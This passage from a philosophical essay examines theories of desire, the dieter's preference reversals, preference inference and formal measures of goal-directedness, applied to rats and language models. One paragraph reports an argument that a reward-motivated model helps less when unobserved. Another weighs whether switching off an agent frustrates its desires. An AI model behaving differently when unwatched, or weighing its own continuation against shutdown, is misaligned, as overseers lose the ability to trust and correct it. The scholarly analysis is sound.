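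The results also pose a problem for Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, because the rats learned a new dislike with almost no dopamine in those regions. They could reply that learning to dislike a taste differs from learning which actions bring rewards, and that their theory involves only the second kind of learning.

### Thoughts that acquire value

Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to work out how to make AI safe, also starts from reward learning but locates desires elsewhere. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes a system that learns a model of the world, learns how desirable each thought or plan is, and acts on the plan it rates highest. He thinks human brains work roughly like this. On his account, desires are whatever makes the system rate one available option above another. Byrnes insists that they are working parts of the system's algorithm, and that it doesn't merely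 act *as if* it had them.

A separate process keeps correcting the ratings. If the system rates an outcome at 10 and the reward turns out to be −5, the process lowers the rating of whatever the system was thinking about at the time. It does this by rule of thumb, without understanding the thoughts it is changing. A simple rule from the psychology of learning shows how this could work:

new value = old value + α × (reward − predicted reward),

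where α sets the speed of learning. Suppose that eating candy gives a reward of 10, that its value starts at zero, and that α is 0.5. The value rises to 5 after the first piece, 7.5 after the second and 8.75 after the third. After ten pieces it is about 9.99, and there is almost no error left to correct.

An adult may learn that candy causes certain signals in her brain, and that these signals predict the reward just as well as candy does. But the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so the thought of the signals gains almost no value, and she goes on wanting candy. Byrnes concludes that a system that learns this way will usually be trying to do something, but usually not to get as much reward as possible. It may come to want reward as well, alongside food and friendship.

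Almost any thought can acquire value in this way. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes imagines a teenager whose hero declares that the moon is awesome. The thought of the moon becomes attractive to her, and so do thoughts that involve it, such as collecting moon-themed trading cards or volunteering for a lunar mission. She would strongly oppose a supervillain's plan to blow up the moon. It makes little sense to call the moon good, and she may know this, but her deliberation has to end in something she simply finds appealing.

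Useful habits also become desirable in themselves. Someone who keeps a to-do list to reach her goals will come to find the list itself somewhat appealing, so she doesn't have to work out its benefit every time. In Byrnes's model, the underlying algorithm doesn't distinguish final desires from instrumental ones. He admits that a system might therefore reflect on its life and choose something like the list over the goals it served.

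He also suggests that the body can adjust desires directly. One part of the brain predicts that a plan will lead to eating a lot. Another part raises the plan's rating when the person is hungry and lowers it when she is full, so she doesn't have to relearn the value of lunch every day.

Schroeder would say that a trained dog's intrinsic desire is for the biscuit, because the biscuit drives its learning. For Byrnes, the dog's desires are what the learning has produced, so they may include sitting on command. Byrnes would also side with Gosling's listener. If someone says "I didn't want to exercise, but I did it anyway", Byrnes replies that she must have found a way of thinking about exercise that made it desirable on balance. He considers this almost true by definition. Desire in Byrnes's sense is thus close to Heathwood's behavioural kind, but it also requires that a learned rating inside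 the system produce the choice.

### A thermostat, a rat and a language model

The theories give these verdicts on a thermostat, a healthy rat and a language model that has finished its training:

| To want something is to ... | Thermostat | Rat | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| tend to do what one believes will bring it about (Smith) | No, unless it has beliefs | Yes | Yes, if some of its states count as beliefs |
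| be disposed to feel attracted to it (Smithies and Weiss) | No | Probably | Only if it can feel |
| have it appear good (Stampe, Oddie) | No | Doubtful | Unclear |
| have a representation of it that drives reward learning (Schroeder) | No | Yes | Probably not after training |
| rate it highly, through learning, when choosing plans (Byrnes) | No | Yes | Depends on what training built |

Hardly any of these theories imply that a thermostat wants anything. On the reward theory, a thermostat that learned from its owner's corrections would be a better candidate for having desires, though it would still have to represent the temperature in the right way. Most of the theories also have the same implication for the rat, unless someone interferes with its dopamine.

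Smithies and Weiss disagree with dispositional theorists most about language models. A dispositional theorist can ask whether a model changes its actions sensibly when its information changes. If someone tells an agent that the file it needs has moved, and the agent looks in the new place, that is some evidence of a belief and a desire working together. For Smithies and Weiss, no amount of such behavior would be enough for desire without feeling.

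The reward theory gives a stranger answer. Developers train many language models with rewards, but a separate program usually calculates the reward, whereas a rat's brain both represents the food and produces the reward signal. The model also normally stops learning from rewards when training ends. Someone could treat the model and its training program as one system. But that would imply that the CoinRun agent wanted the coin throughout training, because only the coin produced reward, even though the agent learned to run past it. It would also imply that the agent wanted nothing after training.

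On Byrnes's account, whether a system really wants something depends on its design. In the systems he has in mind, programmers build in a planner and a learned store of values, and they know where in the computer's memory the values are stored even if they can't interpret them. He contrasts these with systems that aren't designed to plan, where training might or might not produce planning. A language model normally picks its next word without a separate store of values. It may have learned to do something equivalent, but researchers would have to study it to find out. Byrnes limits his plan to AI that learns in roughly the way brains do.

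On *holistic* theories, a creature wants something if it has enough of the features typical of desire, and no single feature is required. Dealy lists several besides action. Desires make people fantasise about their objects and notice things connected with them, and they grow stronger when people dwell on vivid descriptions of those objects. Researchers could look for analogues of all these in a language model. Critics of machine desire care most about the other two features on his list, which are pleasure or disappointment at the outcome and a felt pull towards it.

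### Whether anything is good for a machine

These disagreements have practical consequences if a being's life goes better when it gets what it wants. In *AI Wellbeing*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents have desires and that, according to leading theories of welfare, some existing AI systems therefore have wellbeing. They also argue that a system could have wellbeing without being conscious. They think the chance that existing systems have wellbeing is high enough that people should reconsider how they treat them, though they don't claim to have proved that any do.

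James Fanciullo replied in *Are Current AI Systems Capable of Well-Being?* (2025) that the leading versions of these theories of welfare do not imply that current AI systems are capable of well-being. The answer depends heavily on which version of the desire theory is best, and Heathwood's arguments bear on this, although he wrote them about people.

Parfit imagined giving a man a drug that makes him strongly want another dose every morning. The desire is not unpleasant, the dose brings no pleasure, and the man will always have enough of the drug. If meeting any desire is good for a person, giving him the drug benefits him greatly, and giving him a thousand such desires would benefit him even more. Parfit finds this implausible. Heathwood agrees, as long as the dose doesn't appeal to the man. If it did appeal to him and really had no bad effects, Heathwood thinks getting him to want it would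 be more like introducing him to a new hobby. A developer could likewise create a desire and always meet it by training an agent to want to sort files and then supplying files forever.

Heathwood's other cases have the same pattern. Two friends both long for the last slice of pizza, and one claims to be full so that the other can have it. She gets the outcome she chose and never regrets it, but she has surely given something up. Lois, at a museum, overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be for a dinosaur to eat someone. She now wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur, and would pay more to prevent it than for almost anything else. Her desire is satisfied, but her day is no better than if she had never thought about it. Heathwood's explanation is that satisfying a desire makes someone better off only if the desire involves genuine attraction. Letting her friend have the slice did not appeal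 to the first woman in the way that eating it did, and Lois cannot get worked up about an impossible dinosaur attack.

He then considers a being that has goals and achieves them without caring about any of them. It is excellent at chess and always tries to win, but it feels no joy in winning and doesn't mind losing. Heathwood thinks winning could be good for it only in the way an oil change is good for a car, which he thinks has no moral importance. If winning seems better for it than that, he thinks it is because readers picture someone like Spock from *Star Trek*, who does have feelings and even cries. A being without feelings would get nothing out of winning, just as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue got nothing out of it.

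Heathwood's chess player could be as sophisticated as anyone liked, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini couldn't answer him just by pointing out that a language agent makes, remembers and revises plans and is therefore much richer than Deep Blue. A better objection is that he describes the player as not minding, and most people assume that minding requires feeling. If a state could count as attraction purely because of what it does, such as holding a system's attention and making the system persist, then an unfeeling agent might be attracted to things. Heathwood doesn't define attraction strictly enough to rule this out, though he treats its emotional side as part of it.

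Suppose a developer switches off an agent halfway through a task. If behavioural desires matter morally, she has a reason, however slight, not to do so, because it frustrates the agent's desire to finish. On Heathwood's view, switching the agent off does not harm it unless finishing the task appeals to it.

Heathwood's distinction can also support crediting an animal with a desire it does not act on. Rats without dopamine make no effort to get sugar, so a theory that counts only behavioural desires has difficulty explaining why a few drops on the tongue would be good for them. Heathwood holds that taking pleasure in something is being attracted to it while believing that one has it. If the rats enjoy the taste, on his view they want it while it lasts.

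## The dieter: when a stated goal and an appetite disagree

Unlike a rat, a person can say what she wants, but what she says may conflict with what she does. Suppose a woman who wants to eat less decides on Sunday to skip dessert at a dinner on Friday. She buys vegetables for the week and eats a light lunch on Friday. At dinner the host puts a slice of cake in front of her, and she eats it. On Saturday she regrets it and makes the same plan for the next dinner.

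This example assumes that the dieter knew what was in the cake, that nobody pressed her to eat it, and that she was sincere on Sunday. People sometimes profess goals for reasons other than having them. A 2012 LessWrong post describes a woman who lives on loans from her friends and insists she wants a job, but hardly looks for one. The dieter's vegetables are better evidence of her sincerity than anything she tells her friends, because she bought them when nobody was watching.

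The same post distinguishes urges from goals. An urge is a concrete emotional pull, like wanting the cup of hot cocoa on the table. A goal is what people tell themselves they are aiming for, in deliberate and usually verbal thought. The dieter has a goal of eating less and an urge to eat cake. The post argues that failing to act on a goal does not show that the goal is fake. For example, people are as bad at comparing hospitals for their own treatment as for their parents'. Yet they would run from a tiger, so their laziness about hospitals hardly shows that they don't care about staying alive.

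This is a good reply to anyone who says the dieter can't care about her health because she ate the cake. But it would defend every professed goal if no behavior could count as evidence against one. The dieter's goal looks real because it affects what she does when acting on it is easy, as in the supermarket. If she also bought a cake every Sunday, her plan would be much weaker evidence that she cares about her health.

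What she says on Sunday may also be incomplete. Shaw (2024), in *Urges*, distinguishes an urge from the conscious experience of it, and both from the abilities people use to control it. On Shaw's account, feeling an urge and controlling it both help people become aware of it. The dieter may find out how strongly cake attracts her only when she tries not to eat it.

### Wanting, wanting to want, and wanting a desire to win

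"She wants to eat less" is easy to confuse with two other claims: that she wants to *want* to eat less, and that she wants her desire to eat less to determine what she does at dinner.

The distinction comes from Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which uses "want" very broadly (the 2012 blog post *What is a person, the story continues* reprints the passage). A person can want to do something while strongly preferring to do something else, while feeling nothing about it, or without knowing that she wants it. Eating the cake therefore doesn't show that the dieter had no desire to eat less. Frankfurt reserves the word *will* for a desire that moves someone to act, or would move her if she acted. At dinner the dieter's will is to eat the cake, although she also wants to eat less.

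To show that someone can want a desire he doesn't have, Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts. The doctor thinks he could help them more if he knew what it was like to crave the drug. He wants a real craving, one that would incline him to take the drug. But he doesn't want to take it, so giving it to him now wouldn't satisfy any desire he has. He might even lock the drug away before the craving starts.

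A woman could want to want to eat less in a similar way. Perhaps all her friends diet and she would like to share their interest, but she has no inclination to leave any food on her plate. In that case, she doesn't want to eat less.

Frankfurt uses the term *second-order volition* for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. His example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. Frankfurt argues that this man must already want to concentrate, because he can't coherently want that desire to move him if he doesn't have it. He allows that there may be odd exceptions, such as a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves his hero, without knowing what that is. So if the dieter wants to be moved by her desire to eat less, she does want to eat less.

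An observer could test for these differences. Suppose a host offers a woman two desserts that she likes equally, one half the size of the other. If she wants to eat less, she will take the smaller one. If she only wishes she wanted to eat less, she has no reason to prefer it, though she may buy a book on motivation. If she wants her desire to eat less to outweigh her appetite, she may ask the host in advance not to bring her any dessert.

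Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict. According to the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, she has a desire to take the drug and a desire not to take it, and she wants the second to be her will. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a *wanton*, has the same two desires but no preference about which one she acts on. Both may take the drug equally often. The dieter resembles the unwilling addict because she wants to follow her plan rather than her desire for cake.

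Frankfurt's distinction is about freedom. It doesn't make the losing desire any less real, so it doesn't show that what the dieter *really* wants is to eat less. *freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* gives the example of someone who wants a cookie and eats it. She has acted freely, and she also has freedom of the will to the extent that she can control whether she wants cookies.

We also have reason to distrust the intuition that a person's second-order desires show what she really wants. Many people who hear about Sandra, a heroin addict who wishes she didn't crave heroin, feel that the craving is not part of her true self. In *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, Knobe (2024) argues that this has nothing to do with her rejecting the craving. He reverses the case, imagining that Sandra has a strong aversion to heroin but wishes she didn't, because her friends all use it.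 People tend to think the aversion is part of her true self, even though she rejects it. Knobe's explanation is that people generally take someone's deepest self to be whatever draws her towards the good.

Knobe then describes a student who feels drawn to one subject but, whenever she thinks about it, concludes that she should study another. Neither subject is obviously better. He reports that in such cases most people see the urge as closer to a person's true self than the considered judgement.

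Observers may therefore side with the dieter's plan only because they think that eating less would be good for her. If she were dangerously underweight but still planned to skip meals, gave in to hunger and regretted it, few people would say that the plan expressed what she really wanted, though her desires would have the same structure. Knobe's evidence is about how people judge such cases. It makes the intuition about the addict poor evidence that higher-order desires have special authority, but it can't show that Frankfurt was wrong about freedom. The dieter could also wish that she cared less about dieting, and it isn't clear why any one desire in this series should settle what she really wants.

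### How cake overtakes health

The dieter's plan and her choice can both follow from one fixed set of values, if the way she discounts future rewards is unusual enough. Suppose that the cake is worth 4 to her when she eats it. Skipping it brings a health benefit worth 10, which for simplicity arrives all at once on Monday, three days after the dinner. Suppose also that she values future rewards by the rule

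value = reward / (1 + delay in days).

Her comparison then changes as the dinner approaches:

| When she compares them | Cake | Health benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, five days before dinner | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 | 10/9 ≈ 1.11 |
| Wednesday, two days before | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 | 10/6 ≈ 1.67 |
| Thursday, one day before | 4/2 = 2 | 10/5 = 2 |
| Friday, at the table | 4/1 = 4 | 10/4 = 2.5 |

Until Thursday she prefers to skip the cake, and after that she prefers to eat it, although the rewards stay at 4 and 10 all week. Economists and psychologists call this a *preference reversal*, and they call a discount rule of this shape *hyperbolic*.

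Impatience does not have this effect on someone who discounts rewards by a constant fraction for each day of delay. She may be very impatient, but she keeps to her plans. If each day reduced the value of a reward by 20 percent, the health benefit would be worth about 5.1 at the table and would beat the cake, as it would on Sunday, by the same ratio. If each day reduced the value by 30 percent, the benefit would be worth about 3.4 at the table, and the dieter would have planned from the beginning to eat the cake.

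The rule also partly explains her regret. On Saturday she has already eaten the cake, and the benefit she gave up is only two days away and worth about 3.3. But a woman who had always planned to eat the cake would face the same loss on Saturday, so the dieter's broken plan is better evidence of a reversal than her regret.

People discount at different rates, which we can represent by changing the divisor to 1 + k × delay, where k is a constant for each person. With these rewards, the dieter eats the cake only if k is above 0.5. A friend with the same rewards but a k of 0.4 would value the health benefit at about 4.5 at the table and leave the cake. A third guest might eat the cake because she values the benefit at only 3, even though she doesn't discount at all. Anyone who saw only the dinner couldn't tell her from the dieter.

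### Inferring preferences from broken plans

An observer who assumes that people want whatever they choose can leave them worse off. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of chips, infers that he wants more, and refills the bowl. The guest does want the chips at the time and finishes them too, but he goes home wishing he had eaten fewer.

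Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman wrote a program that allows for this kind of inconsistency (*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, 2015). They worried about cases like that of a man who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model might predict his behaviour well without identifying what he values.

"Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents" uses a map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a donut store on the way and goes in. If she had wanted donuts from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was slightly nearer. Beth takes a longer route to the cafe that keeps her away from the donuts. Alice is a *naive* planner, who assumes that she will later value her options as she does now. Beth is a *sophisticated* planner, who correctly predicts that she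 would give in. The dieter plans like Alice if she trusts herself on Friday, and like Beth if she asks the host not to serve her dessert.

In the program, an agent in state s chooses action a with a probability proportional to

e^(α × EU(a)),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of the action, with later rewards divided by 1 + k × delay. The number α controls how reliably the agent picks the best action. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as α rises it makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed one that arrives a step later, so a donut can be tempting at close range even if the cafe is better overall.

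The program then works backwards from the actions by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ).

Here θ is a complete description of a possible agent, including its utilities, its beliefs about which shops are open, its k and α, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or consistent over time. In Alice's case the program finds that she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, since she headed for it, but not much more, since she didn't walk past the donuts.

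In a harder test, the same person ended two trips at the donut store and a third at the cafe, which she reached by the long route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A version that did not allow for inconsistency over time inferred that she preferred donuts, and had to treat the cafe trip as a random error.

Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent of the answers favoured the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. That range includes an even split, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that people infer preferences by counting choices. If they did, almost everyone would have said donuts.

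Two other experiments tested how people explain the individual trips. In one, 120 people already had evidence that the walker liked the cafe, and knew that she had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In the other, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations, and favoured false beliefs and simple preferences over temptation. One explanation was that the walker hadn't known there was a closer donut store. The program's three leading explanations for each trip matched those of the participants.

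So observers tend to suspect temptation when they have independent evidence, such as the dieter's plans and shopping, that someone wanted the other option.

The experiments compare the program's answers with human judgements about figures on a map, so they can't show that it finds what people really want. Evans and colleagues say that the field needs other standards. The program also treats the undiscounted utilities as the person's preferences and the discounting as a bias, which favours the Sunday plan. This assumption is more controversial for addiction. According to the lecture notes *Savulescu and Foddy*, the two philosophers hold that we don't know whether an addict values anything more than satisfying his addictive desire.

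A person may also break her plans because she hasn't yet learned how to keep them. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how an observer can infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to get what she wants. They assume that her choices improve over time, and prove when various inference methods have guarantees and when no guarantee is possible. If a dieter eats a whole slice in January, half a slice in March and none in June, she fits this assumption, so an observer should give less weight to what she did in January. But if she eats the same slice every Friday for five years, she probably isn't learning in this sense.

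### Four verdicts on the dieter

Someone who takes the intentional stance will say that the dieter wants to eat less and also wants cake. The first attribution predicts what she will do in the supermarket or when a restaurant asks for her order a week ahead, and the second predicts what she will do when a slice is in front of her. On Dennett's view, there need be no further fact about which want is the real one, beyond how well each attribution predicts her behavior.

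A smoker's wish to quit can help predict what he does, even if a model can predict his smoking perfectly without mentioning the wish. He may also buy nicotine patches, avoid certain friends and throw away half a packet, and "he wants to quit" predicts all of this. A smoker whose wish to quit never affected anything he did or said would be a stronger counterexample to Dennett's view.

Goodhart-style accounts give each attribution a range in which it holds. With the numbers above, "she prefers to skip the cake" holds until a day before dinner and fails after that. Both preferences may be competent in Steiner's sense, but they conflict, and neither is one-sided. Steiner's reluctant addict is a similar case. One observer may say he wants heroin and another that he doesn't, even though they agree about everything he does.

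The dieter could settle the matter with a meta-preference, by saying that nobody should judge her wants by what she does in front of a cake. This helps only if she keeps saying it. On Friday evening she may announce that she is tired of living by the rules she set on Sunday, and the observer has to decide which of her two meta-preferences is more stable.

On the internal view, the dieter wants to eat less if something in her represents that outcome and guides what she does. Her shopping suggests that she has such a representation. It is less obvious that she has an opposing goal of eating cake. If she would go looking for the cake when the host had left it in the kitchen, she probably represents it as something to get. But she may only have a habit of finishing whatever is on her plate, which interferes with her one goal. In that case, moving the plate would solve most of her problem.

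Theories that treat desire as more than a tendency to act disagree about the dieter. If desire requires attraction, she plainly wants the cake. She wants to eat less only if a prospect behind the plan attracts her, such as feeling healthier, or if she is averse to the alternative. On Schroeder's theory, what she wants depends on which outcomes drive her reward learning. On Byrnes's account, she must have rated eating the cake above leaving it when she picked up her fork, but her plan was also attractive enough to make her buy vegetables.

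Or perhaps she has no desire to eat less, even on Sunday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think that judging something to be good can move a person to act without any prior desire for it. Her doctor's advice might have convinced her that she ought to eat less, and she might have gone to the vegetable aisle for that reason alone. A follower of Smith would reply that anything that can make her shop this way is already a desire.

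I think the most useful description of the dieter includes both wants and when each one governs what she does. A friend could use it to help her, for example by asking her to choose the menu on Wednesday. A friend who was told that only one of the wants is real would know less about how to help.

### A clinic and a drug

Suppose a clinic controls the dieter's meals for a month. The kitchen sends her small portions, and she has no way to get anything else. She eats less, just as she would if she wanted to. But her meals would be the same if she hated the diet, so they show what the clinic is trying to do and very little about what she wants.

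How she came to be there is much better evidence. If she booked the month herself, she is behaving like Beth on the long route, and like Frankfurt's doctor when he locks away the drug. She expects her desire for cake to override her plan, so she has made sure she can't act on it. If her family sent her against her wishes, her small meals are no evidence that she wants to eat less. An observer could learn more by leaving the kitchen unlocked for an evening, though if she gave in once, that would not show that she had never wanted the diet.

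A drug can change her behaviour without removing her options. Drugs such as semaglutide, which act like the gut hormone GLP-1, reduce appetite in many of the people who take them. If such a drug lowers the value of the cake from 4 to 2 and changes nothing else, she leaves the cake, because the health benefit is still worth 2.5 to her at the table. She discounts the future as steeply as before and her plan for Friday is the same, but her appetite no longer conflicts with it.

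She now eats less, as she wanted. Whether her desire to eat less has *won*, in Frankfurt's sense, depends on what moves her. If she leaves the cake simply because she isn't hungry, that desire plays no part in the choice. It did move her to take the drug, though, and many people would be content with that. Someone who wanted to resist temptation by her own efforts might still feel that she had missed something.

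Another imaginary drug could end the conflict by removing her wish to eat less, so that she would eat the cake without regret. *Goal-thinking vs desire-thinking* describes two attitudes that lead to different views of this drug. Someone who thinks in terms of goals sees a goal as something to accomplish, and would say that on Sunday the dieter should refuse a drug that would make her give hers up. Someone who thinks in terms of desires sees a desire as something to extinguish, and it can be good to swap a difficult desire for an easier one. On this view, both drugs solve her problem.

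Most people would probably accept the first drug and refuse the second. This could be because they think in terms of goals or, as Knobe's examples suggest, because they think eating less is good for her. The case of the underweight dieter helps separate these explanations, because many people would want her to lose the wish to eat less even though it is her considered goal.

### A language model with an instruction it does not follow

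A person's explicit goals can differ from her intrinsic desires. A dieter can state her goal of eating less and consult it when she shops, but she wants to eat less only for the sake of her health. Her desire for the taste of cake is intrinsic, though she has never written it on a list. The goals a person states may therefore include things she wants only as a means to something else, and omit some of her intrinsic desires.

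Something similar can happen with a language model. Suppose a company instructs a model to keep its answers under 100 words, but the model's training mostly rewarded long, thorough ones. When asked about its aim, the model says it tries to be brief. It then writes 400 words, apologises when the user complains, and writes another 400. Its explicit goal comes from the instructions, and its tendency to write at length from training. Researchers have begun to measure such gaps between the goal a model receives and the effort it makes.

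The comparison with the dieter is useful because it shows that the instruction does not prove the model wants to be brief, nor do the long answers prove it wants to be long-winded. But the comparison fails in several ways.

The first difference is that the dieter chose her goal herself, while the company wrote the model's. The model is more like a patient whose doctor has given her a diet sheet. Her ability to repeat the diet doesn't show whether she has adopted it as her own, and the same is true of the model and its instruction.

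The dieter breaks her plan because the cake gets closer while the health benefit still comes three days after it. A language model in ordinary use receives no reward for its answers, so no approaching reward can outweigh the instruction. If it plans a short answer and then writes a long one, there must be another explanation. Training may have made each further paragraph likely once the previous one was written.

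The model's apology is also weaker evidence of a frustrated goal than the dieter's regret. Her regret may last all weekend, spoil her mood and lead her to ask the host for fruit next time. Training can teach a model to apologise after complaints whether or not anything in it corresponds to regret. If the apology doesn't change the model's next answer, there is little reason to treat it as a sign of a frustrated goal.

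Not every trained tendency resembles an appetite, either. Hunger fades after a meal, but a model's habit of writing long answers doesn't weaken after it writes one. The comparison fits better when a model is partly motivated by reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such a model to a hungry dog. The dog obeys a trainer for food only while obeying seems the best way to get it, so it is much less helpful when the trainer can't see it or there is spilled food nearby. Giving the model rewards that are easy to provide in advance might work a little like the dieter's drug, by weakening a motive that competes with the task.

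The dieter has at least one desire on almost any theory, but the model may have none. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a robot as a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", meaning that it carries out its program without aiming at a result. A model that writes 400 words when instructed to write 100 might be similar. The instruction and the model's habit of writing at length would have opposite effects on the output's length, but neither would be a desire.

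In *Human wanting*, tsvibt (2023) warns that people who say another mind "wants" something may draw conclusions that would follow only if that mind were human. When a woman wants to eat less, we can reasonably expect her to welcome help, feel some disappointment when she fails and look for another way to succeed. A developer who says that her model wants to be brief should check for each of these separately.

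She can also test the instruction by deleting it, as she would test an agent's notes. If the answers grow from 400 words to 900, the instruction was limiting a stronger tendency to write at length, much as a diet plan may be why the dieter eats one slice of cake instead of three.

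## How much behaviour can show about a goal

When the developer deletes the instruction and watches the answers grow, she is using behaviour to learn about a goal. She may want to know how strongly the model's behaviour suggests that it has any goal at all, or which goal it has. Researchers have developed some mathematics for both questions. Behaviour can largely answer the first, but the second needs assumptions that observing more behaviour can't supply.

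### Agent or device

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare describing a system by its goal with describing it mechanically. Newton's laws directly predict the curve along which a stone falls, while someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows that curve. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, contains a network that can play well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network is mostly a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. They consider the thermostat a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

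Orseau and colleagues turn this comparison into a calculation, of the same kind as the one in Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization. As there, the observer averages over weighted rules to get M_d, the probability of the behaviour if the system is a device, and over weighted goals to get M_g, its probability if the system is an agent. Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent usually takes one of the best actions for reaching its goal but sometimes makes mistakes. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

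P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The only goals they considered were the four balloons. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows over 100 trillion different rules. The probabilities they report give these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds |
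|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which was 36 steps away | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the direct trip to the magenta one. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, and that this outweighs the detours as evidence. So a system's behaviour can leave little doubt that it is pursuing something, even when it does so badly.

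The random walk shows a limit of the method. Giving each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would have predicted the walk slightly better than either explanation did. The method yields "device" only because the two explanations are its only options.

A verdict of "device" can also mean that the observer has not considered the right kind of agent. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The device explanation did much better than any explanation that gave the triangle one fixed goal. But when Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent explanation did far better than the device explanation.

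Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective, since it depends on the weights the observer starts with. This dependence gets worse if a device can be any computer program. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so the agent explanation can be shorter than the best device explanation only by about the length of the planner. They suggest penalising slow programs. But the agent explanation's planning isn't penalised, so almost everything might then look like an agent, and they propose doubling the penalty for a goal's length to compensate. Adjustments like these are hard to justify independently of the answers the observer hopes to get.

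### Measuring the evidence in bits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. It is how much better an observer can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that the system is pursuing a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of cells. There is cheese at the left or the right, with equal probability. The mouse can tell which, and it moves one way or the other. The goal is to get the cheese, which has a utility U of +1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if it doesn't. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is

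MEG_U(π) = max over q in Q_U of E_π[ Σ_D ( log q(D | s_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ].

Here π is the mouse's actual policy, which gives the probability of each move in each situation. The sum runs over the mouse's decisions D. For each decision, s_D is the information the mouse has and n_D is the number of options. E_π is the average over what happens when the mouse follows π.

Q_U is a set of model policies that the observer compares with the mouse's real policy. They cover every level of success the mouse could have at U, from worst to best, and each is as random as it can be at its level, which is what "maximum entropy" refers to. The observer therefore assumes nothing about the mouse except how well it does by U, and she uses whichever model policy best predicts the mouse's behaviour.

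For a single choice, the model policies have the form

q(d | s) = e^(β × U(d, s)) / Σ e^(β × U(d′, s)),

where the sum in the denominator covers all the options d′. The number β controls how reliably the mouse picks the better option, like α in the program that inferred Alice's and Beth's preferences.

Suppose that the mouse goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best β is then ln 2, or about 0.69, because this makes e^β equal to 2 and e^(−β) equal to 0.5, and 2/(2 + 0.5) is 0.8. With logarithms to base 2, the mouse scores

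0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

A mouse that goes to the cheese every time scores log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. One that goes to it half the time, whichever side it is on, scores 0. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the 80 percent mouse and the perfect one are 0.19 and 0.69.)

The score also grows with the number of decisions. A mouse that made ten such choices could score up to 10 bits. MEG therefore measures how much evidence there is for a goal, so a system with few chances to act can't score highly, however much it may want something. A system also scores 0 for any goal that its actions can't affect.

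In the mouse's case, MEG equals the saving per choice in Steiner's measure of competence before he subtracts the bits needed to state the attribution. MEG does not subtract those bits, so it does not penalise a goal for being contrived. It also does not compare the goal with a simple mechanical rule. A thermostat gets the maximum score for the goal of keeping the room near 20 degrees if the only best policy is to heat when the room is cold and stop when it is warm. Orseau and colleagues would call the same thermostat a borderline case.

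MEG scores depend heavily on what the observer decides to measure. A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, scores 0 for getting cheese but 1 bit for going left. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic system gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. A score can also be misleadingly low if the observer doesn't think to measure what the system is actually pursuing.

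Even with well-chosen measurements, we can infer too narrow a goal. In a grid with a cliff along one edge, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and, at each size, scored an agent that behaved perfectly. Its score for the true goal fell as the target grew, because more policies did well by accident. But when they searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those.

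They also prove that a system can appear at least as goal-directed towards a means as towards its end. If a woman's choices affect her journey only through whether she gets a bus ticket, she scores at least as highly for the ticket as for the journey. This helps an observer who has to judge before the journey happens. But a high score does not distinguish an intrinsic desire from an instrumental one.

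### A goal for every behaviour

An observer who may attribute any goals and beliefs to a system can always find some that fit its behaviour. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* for systems that take inputs and produce outputs step by step. The observer imagines a world that the system supposedly believes it is in and an event that counts as success. She may attribute these beliefs and this goal to the system if its behaviour would give it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined world, which may be quite different from the real one.

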